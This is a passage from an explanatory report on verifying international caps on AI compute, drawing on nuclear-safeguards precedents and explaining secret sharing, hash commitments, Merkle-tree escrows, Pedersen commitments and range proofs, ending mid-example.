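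The hardest negotiations concerned gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Their design is a valuable trade secret that could also help another country build a bomb. *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017) reports that disputes, particularly over inspectors' access to sensitive areas, delayed a standard approach for more than a decade. In November 1980, six holders of the technology began working on the problem with the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate. They took two and a half years to agree on "limited-frequency unannounced access", according to *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* (Menzel, 1984).

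Under this approach, inspectors do most of their work outside the centrifuge halls, where they measure the uranium that enters and leaves. A few times a year they can ask to enter a hall at about two hours' notice. They follow an agreed route and check that nobody has rearranged the pipes to make weapons-grade uranium. Brazil wanted more secrecy and put panels around the centrifuges at its Resende plant. In 2004 it reached a compromise with the IAEA that let inspectors see the surrounding pipes but not the centrifuges.

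Infrequent inspections are risky at large uranium enrichment plants. *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Goldston, Walker and Glaser, 2016) calculates that a commercial plant could rearrange one of its eight units and produce enough weapons-grade uranium for about 17 bombs in a month. Frequent visits would be expensive for both the IAEA and the operator, so the paper proposes instruments that stay in the plant and alert inspectors when something changes.

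A compute agreement could limit access in a similar way. Inspectors could enter a server hall at short notice and count the racks along an agreed route, without tracing the cables or learning the tenants' names. Two hours' notice would probably not give an operator enough time to remove 10,000 undeclared chips undetected. But these visits would reveal each site's location and approximate size, so the inspectors' employer would still have to protect that information.

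### A hub for bank data

The Bank for International Settlements in Basel, which serves central banks, holds data that look more like a compute inventory. Since 2013 its International Data Hub has collected confidential figures on what large banks own and owe. *Remarks at the BIS International Data Hub 10th Anniversary Conference* (Hsu, 2023) traces the hub to the 2008 financial crisis. Each country's supervisors knew how much their own banks stood to lose if a firm such as Lehman Brothers collapsed, but nobody could see the total across countries. The hub was receiving data from 30 banks in 11 jurisdictions by 2023.

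National supervisors collect the figures and send them to the hub, which checks and combines them. At first, the figures included each bank's 50 largest exposures to other firms (Oung, 2013, *Overview of data on G-SIFIs*). Supervisors receive standard reports and can see another country's raw data only with prior consent. Countries share data reciprocally, and each has one vote on a governing group that decides unanimously. If all the authorities agree, staff at selected international institutions can also receive reports, but only with combined figures.

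A compute hub could work in the same way. Each government would send the hub its operators' inventories, and the other governments would receive national totals. The hub could also spot errors that no single government would notice, such as a chip that two countries have declared, or a shipment that left one country but never appeared in the receiving country's inventory.

However, the bank hub relies on national supervisors to send accurate data, which they have little reason to falsify because they all want early warning of a crisis. A state that has exceeded its compute cap has a strong reason to lie, so a compute hub would need inspectors. If the compute hub kept the bank hub's rule that every member must consent to the release of raw data, a state that was hiding chips could veto the investigation.

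### Spying, hacking and alleged leaks

The most serious known misuse of an inspection body took place in Iraq. In 1991 the UN Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. The commission depended on governments for staff, equipment and intelligence. Iraq accused it of spying, but Iraq was hiding weapons programmes and had a motive to discredit the inspectors.

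The accusation was partly true. In January 1999, US officials acknowledged that American intelligence officers had worked with the inspection teams and helped them eavesdrop on Iraqi communications to find hidden weapons. In March, The Washington Post reported that US intelligence had also used the commission's equipment as cover to listen to the Iraqi military for its own purposes, without telling the commission. The former inspector Scott Ritter and others alleged that the United States also used information from inspections to choose targets when it bombed Iraq in December 1998. This allegation is harder to establish because the evidence behind the target list is secret.

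The commission's inspectors left just before the bombing and never returned. A year later, the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a body whose inspectors were UN employees instead of staff on loan from governments, but Iraq didn't admit them until November 2002. The misuse therefore helped to stop weapons inspections in Iraq for almost four years. A compute custodian that borrowed experts from intelligence agencies would run the same risk, but it might be tempted to borrow them because those agencies employ many of the people who are good at finding hidden data centres.

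Outsiders can also attack a custodian. In April 2018, Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers beside the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague, with equipment for breaking into Wi-Fi networks in the boot of their hire car. At the time, the OPCW was working on the poisoning of a former Russian spy in England and an alleged chemical attack in Syria. The Netherlands expelled the men and said it had stopped the operation, while Russia denied any wrongdoing. There is no public evidence that they obtained any data. Even if they had broken into the office Wi-Fi, they probably wouldn't have reached companies' declarations, because the OPCW keeps classified data on a separate network.

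The OPCW has also had leaks from inside. In 2019, internal documents from its investigation in Syria appeared online. An inquiry concluded in 2020 that two former inspectors had breached confidentiality. The inspectors and their supporters said they were exposing flaws in the investigation. The documents didn't contain company secrets, but the leak shows that secrecy agreements don't always stop people who believe they have a good reason to speak.

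Iran's accusations against the IAEA are mostly unproven. After assassins killed several Iranian nuclear scientists between 2010 and 2012, Iranian officials suggested that the killers had used information from the agency. In June 2025, Iranian media said that captured Israeli documents showed the IAEA had given Israel the names of scientists. The IAEA has rejected such claims, and no public evidence from outside Iran has confirmed them. Israel also has capable spies, so it could have learned the names without the IAEA.

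Other breaches are well established. News agencies regularly quote the IAEA's confidential reports on Iran within hours of their release to member states. In 2012, hackers published contact details of experts who had worked with the agency, and the IAEA confirmed that the details came from an old server. Neither breach supports the claim about the scientists. However, a custodian can lose a state's cooperation even if an accusation is false. Iran passed a law suspending its cooperation with the agency shortly after the war of June 2025.

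### Where a compute custodian could keep the records

An international secretariat like the OPCW's would suit an agreement with many members. It could hire its own staff, and no single government would control it. But holding every country's inventory in one place would make it a very attractive target for spies. Smaller operators might benefit most, since a secretariat could combine or withhold their figures before anything reached a foreign government.

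A body run by two states would involve fewer people. Brazil and Argentina have had one since 1991, a joint agency that sends each country's inspectors to the other's nuclear sites. If the United States and China copied this model, Chinese inspectors would read American operators' records. The public and other countries would not see the records, but the foreign government that operators probably fear most would.

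The records could also stay in the host state, where inspectors would read them in a secure room. They could take notes on agreed points but couldn't copy the files. An inspector might remember that A has 500,000 H100e, but nobody could memorise 70,000 serial numbers. This arrangement might also be easier for China, whose laws restrict the export of important data. Its main weakness is that the host state could change the records between visits, though a cryptographic commitment would expose such a change. The host could still lock the room during a dispute, when the verifier would most need the evidence.

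### Dividing the records among several holders

A fourth design removes the need to trust any one holder. Threshold secret sharing, which Adi Shamir and George Blakley invented independently in 1979, turns a secret into several numbers, called shares, that different holders keep. A set number of holders can recover the secret by combining their shares, but a smaller group learns nothing about it.

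Suppose that the secret is D's capacity of 70,000 H100e, written as 70, and that any two of three holders should be able to recover it. Two points determine a straight line, while infinitely many lines pass through one point. Shamir's method therefore hides the secret at the start of a line, where *x* = 0, and gives each holder one later point. The computer picks a random slope, here 23:

*y* = 70 + 23*x*

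All the arithmetic wraps around at 101, as the hours on a clock wrap around at 12. For example, 116 becomes 116 − 101, or 15.

| Holder | *x* | 70 + 23*x* | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Host state | 1 | 93 | 93 |
| Verifier | 2 | 116 | 15 |
| Neutral body | 3 | 139 | 38 |

If the verifier and the neutral body combine their shares, they find that the line rises by 38 − 15 = 23 at each step. They go back two steps from the verifier's share and get 15 − 46 = −31, which wraps around to 70. Any other pair gets the same answer.

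The verifier's share is only the number 15. If the secret were 40, a slope of 38 would produce that share, since 40 + 76 = 116, which wraps around to 15. For every possible secret from 0 to 100, exactly one slope gives 15. The computer chose the slope at random, so the share doesn't make any secret more likely than another. Without the wrap-around, shares would leak information. For example, a holder with a share of 93 who knew that the slope was positive could tell that the secret was less than 93.

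The host state would encrypt the whole inventory with a long random key and split only the key into three shares. The encrypted file could then sit on an ordinary server. With this 2-of-3 arrangement, the host couldn't block an investigation, because the verifier and the neutral body could open the file together. The host would have to trust the neutral body not to do so without good reason. Requiring all three shares would make the file safer, but the host could then block an investigation by refusing to cooperate, and losing a single share would make the file unreadable.

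A thief might steal one share this year and another next year. To guard against this, the holders can refresh their shares by adding points from a new random line that starts at zero. With a slope of 40, they add 40, 80 and 120, and the shares become 32, 95 and 57. Any two of these still give 70, but a thief who combined the host's old share of 93 with the verifier's new share of 95 would get 91.

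Secret sharing protects the inventory only while nobody is using it. When two holders open the file to check an entry, both can see everything in it. They could reduce the exposure by encrypting each operator's records with a different key, so that an inquiry into operator B wouldn't reveal operator D's records. Other methods can compute a total from the shares without opening the file. Secret sharing also can't show that the host put the correct inventory into the file.

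### The draft treaty's technical body

In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the technical body's division for handling incoming information must protect commercial, industrial and state secrets. But Article X requires the body to give the United States and China everything it receives or produces. The text names registers explicitly and says the body "does not filter or withhold information" from the two governments.

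The same article appears to cover even more sensitive material. Before a developer starts a training run above 10²² operations, its government must report the code and the training data to the technical body. The treaty lets staff review this material at the site, requires a log of their access, and bars inspectors from taking data away. It doesn't explain how these limits fit with the duty to pass on everything. The chip registers have no similar protection, even if training data stay at the site.

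The technical body would therefore act as a custodian of inventories, withholding them from most countries but not from the United States and China. Those two governments would receive the full register of every other member, including each other's. An operator in the five-operator country would have to share its inventory with the governments of its two most powerful groups of competitors, while its own government would have no equal right to see those competitors' inventories.

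Scher and colleagues accept leaks of sensitive information as one of the drawbacks of their proposal. They believe that the United States and China will each insist on verification based on its own analysis. This may be right, since neither country is likely to rely on a new international body for something it considers vital to its survival. Full access also lets each government compare the register with its own intelligence.

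The treaty could allow much of that comparison without anyone handing over the register. If US intelligence found a large data centre in China, it could ask the technical body whether the address was on the register. A strict limit on the number of questions would stop either government from reconstructing the whole register. But every question would reveal to the technical body, and perhaps to China, what US intelligence had found. The treaty could also borrow a rule that intelligence agencies often use, which bars anyone from passing on information without the supplier's consent. Scher and colleagues mention this rule as a model for research secrets but don't apply it to chip registers.

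### A computer as custodian

A computer that both sides have secured could replace human inspectors. It would take in the full inventory, run a program that both sides had checked, and output only a verdict. *AI Verification* (Harack 2026) argues that this has a major advantage over human inspectors, because programmers can write code that keeps only the result. Experts from both sides can read every line of that code, but nobody can check what an inspector will remember or repeat.

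Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describe how such a system could check AI training. A similar process could check an inventory:

1. Both sides inspect a small data centre in a neutral country, including its hardware and code, and control who and what can enter.
2. The host state sends in its encrypted inventory.
3. The computer confirms that the inventory matches a commitment the state made earlier.
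4. It adds up the capacity and compares the total with the cap.
5. Both sides receive the verdict, and the computer deletes the inventory.

To make theft harder, the system could encrypt all outgoing data with keys from both sides, so that neither could read a file without the other. A neutral party could hold a third set of keys.

The verifier could also enter secret information of its own. Suppose it has identified 40 large data centres in the host state from satellite images. The program could compare their addresses with the inventory and tell the verifier which of the 40 are missing. The host wouldn't learn which sites the verifier had found, and the verifier wouldn't see the rest of the inventory. The program would have to limit how many addresses the verifier can enter. Otherwise, the verifier could enter every industrial building in the country and work out the full list.

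Some of the technology already exists. Harack describes a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic. They ran code on private data from more than one organisation, and all of them could inspect the code. The demonstration relied on confidential computing, a feature of many modern chips that shields data from the owner of the machine. Harack thinks this is probably good enough for commercial secrets, but warns that its designers didn't build it to withstand the United States or China.

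No existing system fully meets the standard that Harack and colleagues set, although they think current hardware could come close. Baker and colleagues also want small "trusted clusters" that both sides can physically secure, which they list among the things still to be built. One difficulty is that a sabotaged machine could hide stolen data in its normal output, for example in the last digits of a timestamp, or leak it through sound or radio waves.

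An inventory should be easier to protect than AI training. A yes-or-no answer can carry little hidden data, especially if the machine releases it at a fixed time. The calculation is also small enough to run on older processors, which are easier to inspect. At 100 bytes per chip, a list of a million chips would take up about 100 megabytes.

Researchers in nuclear disarmament have already tried to build a device that could measure a warhead's radiation and show whether the warhead was genuine without revealing its design. In 2019, Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser built a prototype around the 6502, a 1975 processor used in the Apple II home computer. The chip is simple enough to examine closely, and nobody in 1975 would have thought of sabotaging it to cheat in a future disarmament inspection.

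The parties would still need people to approve new versions of the program and settle disputes. If the computer reported that a state had exceeded its cap, the state could blame a fault, and nobody could check that claim once the inventory was gone. To allow a check, the parties could keep an encrypted copy for a few years and divide its key among three holders, so that any two could decrypt the copy and re-examine the result.

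## How can a state commit to an inventory and reveal it in stages?

If the inventory stays with the host state, a commitment lets the verifier check that nobody has rewritten it since the declaration. The state can commit to every entry on the first day and disclose them piece by piece.

### How a commitment works

A simple commitment is a hash, the fixed-length output that a hash function computes from a text. SHA-256, a widely used US standard, produces 256 bits (32 bytes) whether the text is a single number or a list of a million chips. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing one digit gives a completely different one. To commit to a record, the state hashes it and gives the verifier the hash. To open the commitment, the state hands over the record, and the verifier hashes it and checks that the result matches the hash received earlier.

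A commitment is hiding if nobody can work out the record from the hash. It is binding if the state can't open it to a different record later.

To break the binding property, a state would need two inventories with the same hash (a collision). Finding one for a hash of *n* bits takes about 2^(*n*/2) attempts, or 2¹²⁸ for SHA-256. At a billion billion attempts a second, that would take about 10 trillion years. The state would have to prepare both inventories before it committed. If it decided to cheat only after committing, it would have to find a second inventory that matched the existing hash, which takes about 2²⁵⁶ attempts.

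### Why a chip count needs a blinding value

A hash hides a long, unpredictable text well, but a chip count is short and easy to guess. Suppose the state publishes the hash of operator D's chip count, which is 40,000. A rival can hash every number from 1 to 1,000,000 on a laptop in about a second and see which result matches. Adding the location and chip type to the record hardly helps, because the rival may know the location from satellite images, and 20 possible chip types give only 20 million combinations.

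People have made this mistake with personal data. There are only a billion possible nine-digit US Social Security numbers, so someone can hash them all and build a look-up table (Cook 2019, *hashing pii does not protect privacy*). FTC staff have repeated a warning that someone can reverse the hash of such a number in less time than it takes to get a cup of coffee.

As with serial numbers, the state solves this by adding a long random number, called a blinding value or salt, to the record before hashing it. A blinding value of 256 random bits has about 10⁷⁷ possibilities, so the rival can no longer test even one chip count. The state reveals the blinding value only when it opens the commitment. The computer scientist Edward Felten, who wrote the original warning, said on the FTC's technology blog in 2012 that a salt gives a strong guarantee if it is truly random and stays secret.

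Both the blinding value and the hash have to be long enough. Patton and Podvig's *Verification Without a Treaty*, a 2025 report from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, gives an example in which a state seals a list of empty missile silos. For illustration, the report adds a ten-digit random number to each silo's name and prints only the first eight characters of each hash. If a state published the full hashes but kept the ten-digit numbers, an opponent would have to test 10 billion numbers for each of 300 silos, or 3 trillion combinations, which a good graphics card could do in minutes.

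If the state instead published only the eight characters, it could cheat. Eight characters allow about 4.3 billion hashes, fewer than the 10 billion random numbers available. For any silo it chose, the state would have about a 90% chance of finding a number that produced the published characters, and could then claim that the entry had always referred to that silo.

### A Merkle tree of sites

If the state hashed its whole inventory as one text, it would have to reveal everything to prove anything. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, lets it open one entry at a time. Suppose that the five operators have seven sites between them, and the state adds an empty entry to make eight:

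| Entry | Site | Capacity (H100e) |
|---:|---|---:|
| 1 | A, east | 300,000 |
| 2 | A, west | 200,000 |
| 3 | B | 250,000 |
| 4 | C | 150,000 |
| 5 | D, north | 20,000 |
| 6 | D, south | 50,000 |
| 7 | E | 30,000 |
| 8 | Empty | 0 |

The state hashes the eight entries, using a separate blinding value for each. It joins the hashes in pairs (1 with 2, 3 with 4, and so on) and hashes each pair to get four new hashes. It repeats this step to get two hashes, then one. This last hash, the root, is a commitment to the whole inventory, and the state publishes only the root.

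To open the entry for D's southern site, the state gives the verifier the record, its blinding value and three other hashes. The verifier then works up the tree:

1. It hashes the record with the blinding value to get hash 6.
2. It combines this with hash 5, which the state has supplied, to get the hash of pair 5–6.
3. It combines this with the supplied hash of pair 7–8 to get the hash of entries 5–8.
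4. It combines this with the supplied hash of entries 1–4 and checks that the result is the published root.

If the state had changed the southern site's capacity to 40,000 H100e, the last step would give a different root. The verifier learns nothing about the other sites' contents, because it sees only hashes that include secret blinding values.

The proof stays short even for a long list. A tree with a million entries has 20 levels, so opening one entry takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The number of levels reveals roughly how long the list is, but the state can hide the true number of sites by adding more empty entries.

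### From conventional forces to warheads

Arms control experts considered commitments long before anyone proposed counting AI chips. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) credits the physicist Richard Garwin with an early version of the idea. In *Verification of Limits on Conventional Forces in Europe (CFE)* (1990), Garwin suggested that NATO and the Soviet bloc could use commitments to declare where their forces were.

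The US National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) develops this idea for nuclear weapons inventories. It describes four levels of detail: a total, numbers by type and status, numbers by site, and a list of every weapon with its serial number and location. States would normally start with the total and add detail as trust grew. But totals are the easiest figures to falsify, so the other side would have to wait years for the good evidence it needed to build that trust.

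The study proposed that states exchange complete lists in sealed form at the start. It compared this to a sealed auction bid, except that nobody can open the envelope without the bidder's help. Each side could ask to see a small random sample of entries and check them on site.

States could encrypt their lists instead of hashing them and release the key to each entry when its turn came, but the other side would then hold the whole list in coded form and could read it if it ever broke the cipher or stole the keys. A hash with a long enough blinding value doesn't carry this risk. In the National Research Council's example, the blinding value is a 1,024-bit random number and the hash is 160 bits long. Any possible record would match that hash with an enormous number of different random numbers, so even unlimited computing power couldn't show which record was the real one.

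Glaser and Philippe (2017), in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification*, gave two reasons to commit early. A state that had sealed its records years before a treaty could later open them to prove a particular warhead's history. Inspectors could also compare opened entries with the warheads at a site without tagging them. Both reasons apply to chips. Governments could exchange roots today at almost no cost and decide years later whether to open anything.

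### The escrow for North Korea

*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) gives the most detailed design for staged disclosure. The United States had asked North Korea for a full declaration of its nuclear weapons and sites. North Korea had reason to refuse, because the declaration would also serve as a list of targets if the talks collapsed. With the escrow, North Korea could hand over a single hash at the first meeting and reveal the sites it covered as negotiations progressed.

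The escrow is a Merkle tree with an entry for every point on a map grid. The grid covers the country from 37.5° to 43.5° north and from 124° to 131° east, with points one minute of arc (a sixtieth of a degree) apart. That makes 7 × 6 × 60² = 151,200 points, spaced about 1.15 miles apart north to south and 0.89 miles apart east to west. The state writes each point's two coordinates in binary and joins them into an 18-bit key. The point (420, 360), for example, has the key 110100100101101000. Starting from the root, each bit determines whether to go left or right at the next branch, so the key leads to exactly one entry.

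North Korea probably has only 100 to 200 relevant sites, so more than 99.8% of the grid's entries would record that nothing is there. The state commits to these empty entries too, and from the outside they look the same as the others. This lets it prove either that a site is in the inventory or that it is not, whereas an ordinary list would only let it prove that a site is included.

This allows the United States to ask about a suspicious place by sending its coordinates. North Korea then opens the entry for that point. If the entry contains a site, the two sides wait and inspect it later. If the entry is empty, North Korea has to accept a special inspection to show that nothing forbidden is happening there. Because this could expose any omission, North Korea would have a reason to declare everything at the start. As with a custodian, the agreement would have to limit the number of questions.

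Each entry has two layers. The outer message contains:

- a random number from North Korea, which serves as the blinding value
- a random number from the inspectors
- the type, coordinates and status of the site
- the hash of the inner message.

The inner message lists the site's contents, such as the number of warheads and missiles and the amounts of uranium and plutonium. North Korea can open the outer message to show where a site is and keep the inner one sealed until just before an inspection. The inner message needs its own blinding value, because anyone who sees the outer message also sees the inner hash and could otherwise check guesses about the number of warheads against it.

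The inspectors' random number shows that the state made the commitment after receiving the number, much as a newspaper in a photograph shows that the photograph was taken no earlier than that day. North Korea couldn't hand over a commitment that it had prepared years before. The number doesn't prove that the data are current, though, because North Korea could still copy old figures into a new commitment.

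Philippe and colleagues also describe how a state could repeat the declaration at regular intervals. It would sign each new commitment so that it couldn't later deny having made it. The signature would also cover a hash of the previous signed commitment, linking the declarations in a chain. If the state tried to replace last year's declaration, every later link would fail to match.

### If someone breaks the hash function

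Hash functions can fail during the life of a treaty. In 2005 the National Research Council wrote that experts had found no deficiency in SHA-1, which it used as its example. In 2017 researchers produced two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. A state that kept using SHA-1 could have committed to two inventories at once and later revealed whichever suited it. It couldn't have rewritten a declaration from 2005 this way, because a cheat has to prepare both versions before committing.

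The parties can guard against cheating by hashing the inventory with two functions and publishing both results. To cheat, a state would then need two inventories whose hashes match under both functions. Using two functions also means that neither side has to trust one the other chose. Perry combines SHA-256 with a Russian standard, and a US-Chinese agreement could combine it with the Chinese standard, SM3.

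However, publishing two hashes side by side protects binding better than hiding. If one function leaked part of the record, its published hash would reveal that part even if the other function were secure. Philippe and colleagues point to more elaborate combinations that keep every property as long as one of the functions has it. They also suggest that states make new commitments with different functions if doubts arise about the original ones. States would have to do this before anyone could produce collisions in practice.

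### An order of release for data centres

More recently, Patton and Podvig proposed using the escrow for a state that promises to keep at least 200 of its 300 silos empty. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) cites it as a way for AI developers to keep a signed record of their code that inspectors could audit later. The design would need some changes to work for a compute declaration.

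A grid with the same spacing over the contiguous United States would have about 5.2 million points and 23-bit keys, and an ordinary computer could still build the tree in under a minute. But data centres cluster, so in a place like northern Virginia a single grid point could cover several competitors' buildings. Each entry should therefore be the root of a smaller tree with a branch for every operator, so that opening D's record doesn't expose its neighbours' records.

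The fields within a record also need separate seals. In the North Korean design, the state reveals a site's location before its contents. Perry instead gives every field its own blinding value, so a state can open any field in any order. This suits data centres better, because the most sensitive field may be the chip mix at a large site and the address at a small one.

A reasonable order would start with what outsiders can already find out:

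| Stage | What the state opens | What triggers it |
|---:|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing (it hands over a signed root and states its total) | The state joins, or talks begin |
| 2 | Operators and addresses of large sites | All parties have exchanged roots |
| 3 | Chip types and quantities at a few sites, including some small ones | A random draw the day before an inspection |
| 4 | Identifiers of individual chips | Inspectors at the site point to the chips |
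| 5 | Interconnects | Inspectors find something that the other fields can't explain |
| 6 | Tenants | A dispute that a neutral body agrees it can't settle otherwise |

D could instead reveal its plans on a timetable. It could seal a notice before it moves 10,000 chips and open it once they are running, when rivals can no longer use the news to outbid D for power or land. This wouldn't satisfy the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, because the technical body has to approve each move in advance and so needs to read the notice before the chips move.

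At the first stage, the verifier can't check the stated total against the sealed entries, because ordinary hashes, unlike some other kinds of commitment, can't be added together.

Neither side should be able to influence the draw at the third stage. Patton and Podvig suggest using a public source of random numbers, such as the University of Chile's, which uses earthquake signals, bus data and other inputs. Anyone can later confirm which number it published at a given minute, and so which entry the state had to open. The state must hand over its root before the draw so that it can't change the inventory after learning the result.

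Entries opened at random are much better evidence than entries the host chooses. If a fifth of the entries are false and the verifier opens ten at random, the chance of finding at least one false entry is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If the host chooses the ten, it can avoid the false ones. Philippe and colleagues expect that North Korea might still insist on choosing, and might begin with sites that are already known.

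A random draw works less well for data centres than for missiles, because a few sites hold most of the chips. Suppose a country has 100 sites and lies about one that is large enough to put the country over the cap. If the verifier opens ten sites at random, it has a 10% chance of including that one. The verifier should therefore open all the largest sites and draw at random from the rest. It can judge which sites are large from their power supply and cooling.

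Parties might also agree to take turns opening entries, so that if the talks broke down, neither would have opened many more than the other. But China would give away more with each entry than the United States would, so taking turns wouldn't make their disclosures equal.

Opening an entry can't be undone, and it lets the verifier prove to others what the state declared. If an official leaked an opened entry about D's chips to a competitor, the competitor could check it against the signed root and confirm that the state had declared it, whereas D could dismiss a leaked spreadsheet as fake. States should therefore show the most sensitive entries to inspectors on site and not let them take copies of the blinding values.

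### False entries and refusals

A commitment proves that a record hasn't changed, but not that it was true. If operator B has 250,000 H100e and the state commits to 200,000, the entry will still open correctly. Only a physical check can expose the lie. The commitment still makes lying riskier, because the state must choose its false figures before it knows which sites inspectors will visit or what foreign intelligence has found, and it can't change them later.

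The state can also refuse to open an entry, and the mathematics cannot force it to. An agreement could penalize refusal by counting a sealed entry against the cap. If each refusal added 300,000 H100e to the declared total, a single refusal would take the example country from 1,000,000 to 1,300,000, above its cap of 1,200,000. A state with an honest reason to refuse, such as a site that serves its armed forces, could let a neutral body look at the entry instead.

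Secret sharing offers a stronger safeguard if the state also deposits an encrypted copy of the records and blinding values when it commits. But this gives up the escrow's main attraction, that nothing leaves the state's control until it agrees. North Korea would probably not have accepted this, though a country that mainly wants to protect commercial secrets might.

A state could also claim that it had lost the blinding values. Perry reduces this risk by calculating all of them from one secret key, so the state has to store only that key and the records. But anyone who stole the key could test guesses about the contents of every sealed entry in the country. Giving each operator its own key would limit the damage.

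### Stocks that change every week

Philippe and colleagues designed the escrow for a freeze, in which North Korea would stop making weapons and agree not to move them between sites. Data centres can't freeze their inventories, because operators install new chips, remove broken ones and move others between buildings all the time. The registry that Scher and Thiergart describe would need an update at every sale. If the state seals an inventory on 1 January that lists 50,000 H100e at D's southern site, and inspectors count 56,000 there in mid-February, they can't tell whether D has received a delivery since or the state lied.

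The state needs to seal each change to its inventory when it happens, because if it made new commitments only every 90 days, inspectors would usually arrive between two of them. In Perry's system for nuclear warheads, each event in a warhead's life, such as a move or a repair, produces a new sealed record containing the hash of the previous one. The other side can't tell which records belong to the same warhead, or how many warheads there are, until the state reveals some of these links. The inventors demonstrated a prototype to the US State Department in 2023.

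The same system could track batches of chips. If D received 6,000 H100e, it would seal a record of the delivery the same day. If inspectors later found 56,000 H100e, D would open the January entry and the delivery record, and the two figures would add up to the inspectors' count.

The storage and computing needs are modest, apart from one step. Perry's prototype took about 0.16 seconds to seal a record and 0.08 seconds to check an opened one. A verifier that received 10,000 updates a day for 30 years would store only about 22 gigabytes. The slow step is producing a zero-knowledge proof that an update follows the treaty's rules. Each proof took about 37 minutes on a rented server, so 10,000 updates a day would keep about 260 such servers constantly busy. The system can seal and open records without these proofs, but the verifier would then learn of a forbidden move only if it happened to open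 the right record.

Frequent updates can leak information even while they stay sealed. If D sends a commitment on the same day that satellite images show lorries at its southern site, a rival can guess what the record contains. D could hide the timing by sending the same number of commitments every night, adding empty ones as needed.

Opened records can also reveal something about sealed ones. In Perry's example, the United States opens two fields and a link to show that a warhead was under maintenance in Texas. Russia can then work out where the warhead was at the previous step, because the treaty's rules restrict which events may follow one another. Similarly, if D opens a record of 5,000 chips arriving from its northern site, D also reveals that the northern site has 5,000 fewer.

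Reusing blinding values would also leak information. Each time the state opens D's southern entry in the example tree, it must also show the hash of the northern one. If the northern record and its blinding value haven't changed since the last quarter, the hash will be the same, and the verifier will know that D hasn't added any chips there. The state should choose new blinding values for every declaration, even for records that haven't changed.

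D could still cheat by leaving a delivery of 10,000 chips unrecorded and sealing the record only if inspectors announced a visit. To prevent this, the agreement could require operators to seal a record before the chips arrive, and accept no new records for a site once the draw has selected it. The National Research Council recommends a similar rule for weapons, with no movement in or out of the storage area from the moment inspectors choose it until they finish. A data centre could pause deliveries for a day or two while its existing chips kept running.

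## How can a state prove that its total is under a cap without showing the parts?

The example country can commit to each operator's capacity using a kind of commitment that, unlike an ordinary hash, lets the verifier add the figures without seeing them. It can then use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the total is under the cap. Such a proof convinces the verifier that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else about the data.

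### Commitments that add up

The cryptographer Torben Pedersen published the most widely used commitment of this kind in 1991. To seal a number *x*, the state picks a random blinding value *r* and calculates:

*C* = *g*^*x* × *h*^*r*

Here *g* and *h* are fixed, public numbers. When the verifier multiplies two commitments, the exponents add, so the product is a commitment to the sum of the hidden values.

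For a small example, let *g* be 2 and *h* be 3, and let all results wrap around at 23:

| Hidden value | Blinding value | Calculation | Commitment |
|---:|---:|---|---:|
| 5 | 4 | 2⁵ × 3⁴ = 32 × 81 = 2,592 | 16 |
| 2 | 5 | 2² × 3⁵ = 4 × 243 = 972 | 6 |
| 7 | 9 | 2⁷ × 3⁹ = 128 × 19,683 = 2,519,424 | 4 |

The verifier sees only 16 and 6. It multiplies them to get 96, which wraps around to 4. This is the commitment to 5 + 2 = 7 with blinding value 4 + 5 = 9.

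The commitment 16 doesn't reveal the 5, because it could also hide 0 with blinding value 6, or 1 with blinding value 10. The exponents wrap around at 11, since 2¹¹ and 3¹¹ both come to 1. For each value from 0 to 10, exactly one blinding value gives 16, so even a verifier with unlimited computing power couldn't tell which value the state had committed to.

The commitment is binding only if the state doesn't know which power of *g* equals *h*. In the example, the exponent is easy to find, since 2⁸ = 256 wraps around to 3. A state that knows this can work out that 2² × 3³ also gives 16, and claim it had sealed a 2. Finding the exponent is called the discrete logarithm problem. Real systems make it hard by using much larger groups, usually points on an elliptic curve, with about 2²⁵⁶ elements instead of 11. They also derive *h* from a public text with a hash function, so that nobody can choose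 an *h* whose exponent they already know.

### Proving a total or a limit

If the state is willing to declare its total, it can keep the separate rows hidden without a zero-knowledge proof. The state reveals the sum of the five blinding values, and the verifier multiplies the five commitments and checks that the product opens to 1,000,000.

To hide the total as well, the state has to prove that the unused part of its allowance isn't negative. The verifier can calculate a commitment to this unused part by dividing *g*^cap by the product of the commitments. With a cap of 10 in the small example, 2¹⁰ wraps around to 12, and 12 ÷ 4 = 3. This is a commitment to the unused part, 10 − 7, which is also 3 by coincidence. *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (2026) uses the same step to show that enough time passed between two points while a text was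 being written, without revealing when they were.

The state also has to prove that no single entry is negative. Suppose the country really has 1,250,000 H100e, 50,000 over its cap. It could invent a sixth operator and seal −100,000 for it. The hidden total would fall to 1,150,000, and the five real entries would still open correctly. Cryptocurrencies that hide payment amounts face the same problem, because a user could create money with a secretly negative amount, as Chain's *Faster Bulletproofs with Ristretto & AVX2* (2018) explains.

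Both tasks require a range proof, which shows that a hidden number lies between two limits. Even single entries need an upper limit, because the exponents wrap around. In the small example, −2 is the same as 9, so a negative number looks like a large positive one. The proof rules out negative entries by showing that every entry is far too small to have wrapped around.

### Inside a range proof

A range proof splits the hidden number into binary digits and shows that each digit is 0 or 1. A number with 21 binary digits can't be negative or exceed 2,097,151. In older designs, the state commits to each digit separately, and the verifier combines the digit commitments to check that the digits make up the original number.

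The state must show that a digit is 0 or 1 without revealing which. It is easier to start with a proof that a commitment hides 0. Such a commitment is just a power of *h*, so the state only has to show that it knows the exponent. Suppose the commitment is 18, which is 3⁹ after wrapping around:

1. The state picks a secret random number, 7, and sends 3⁷, which wraps around to 2.
2. The verifier replies with a random challenge, 2.
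3. The state answers with 7 + 2 × 9 = 25, which wraps around to 3.
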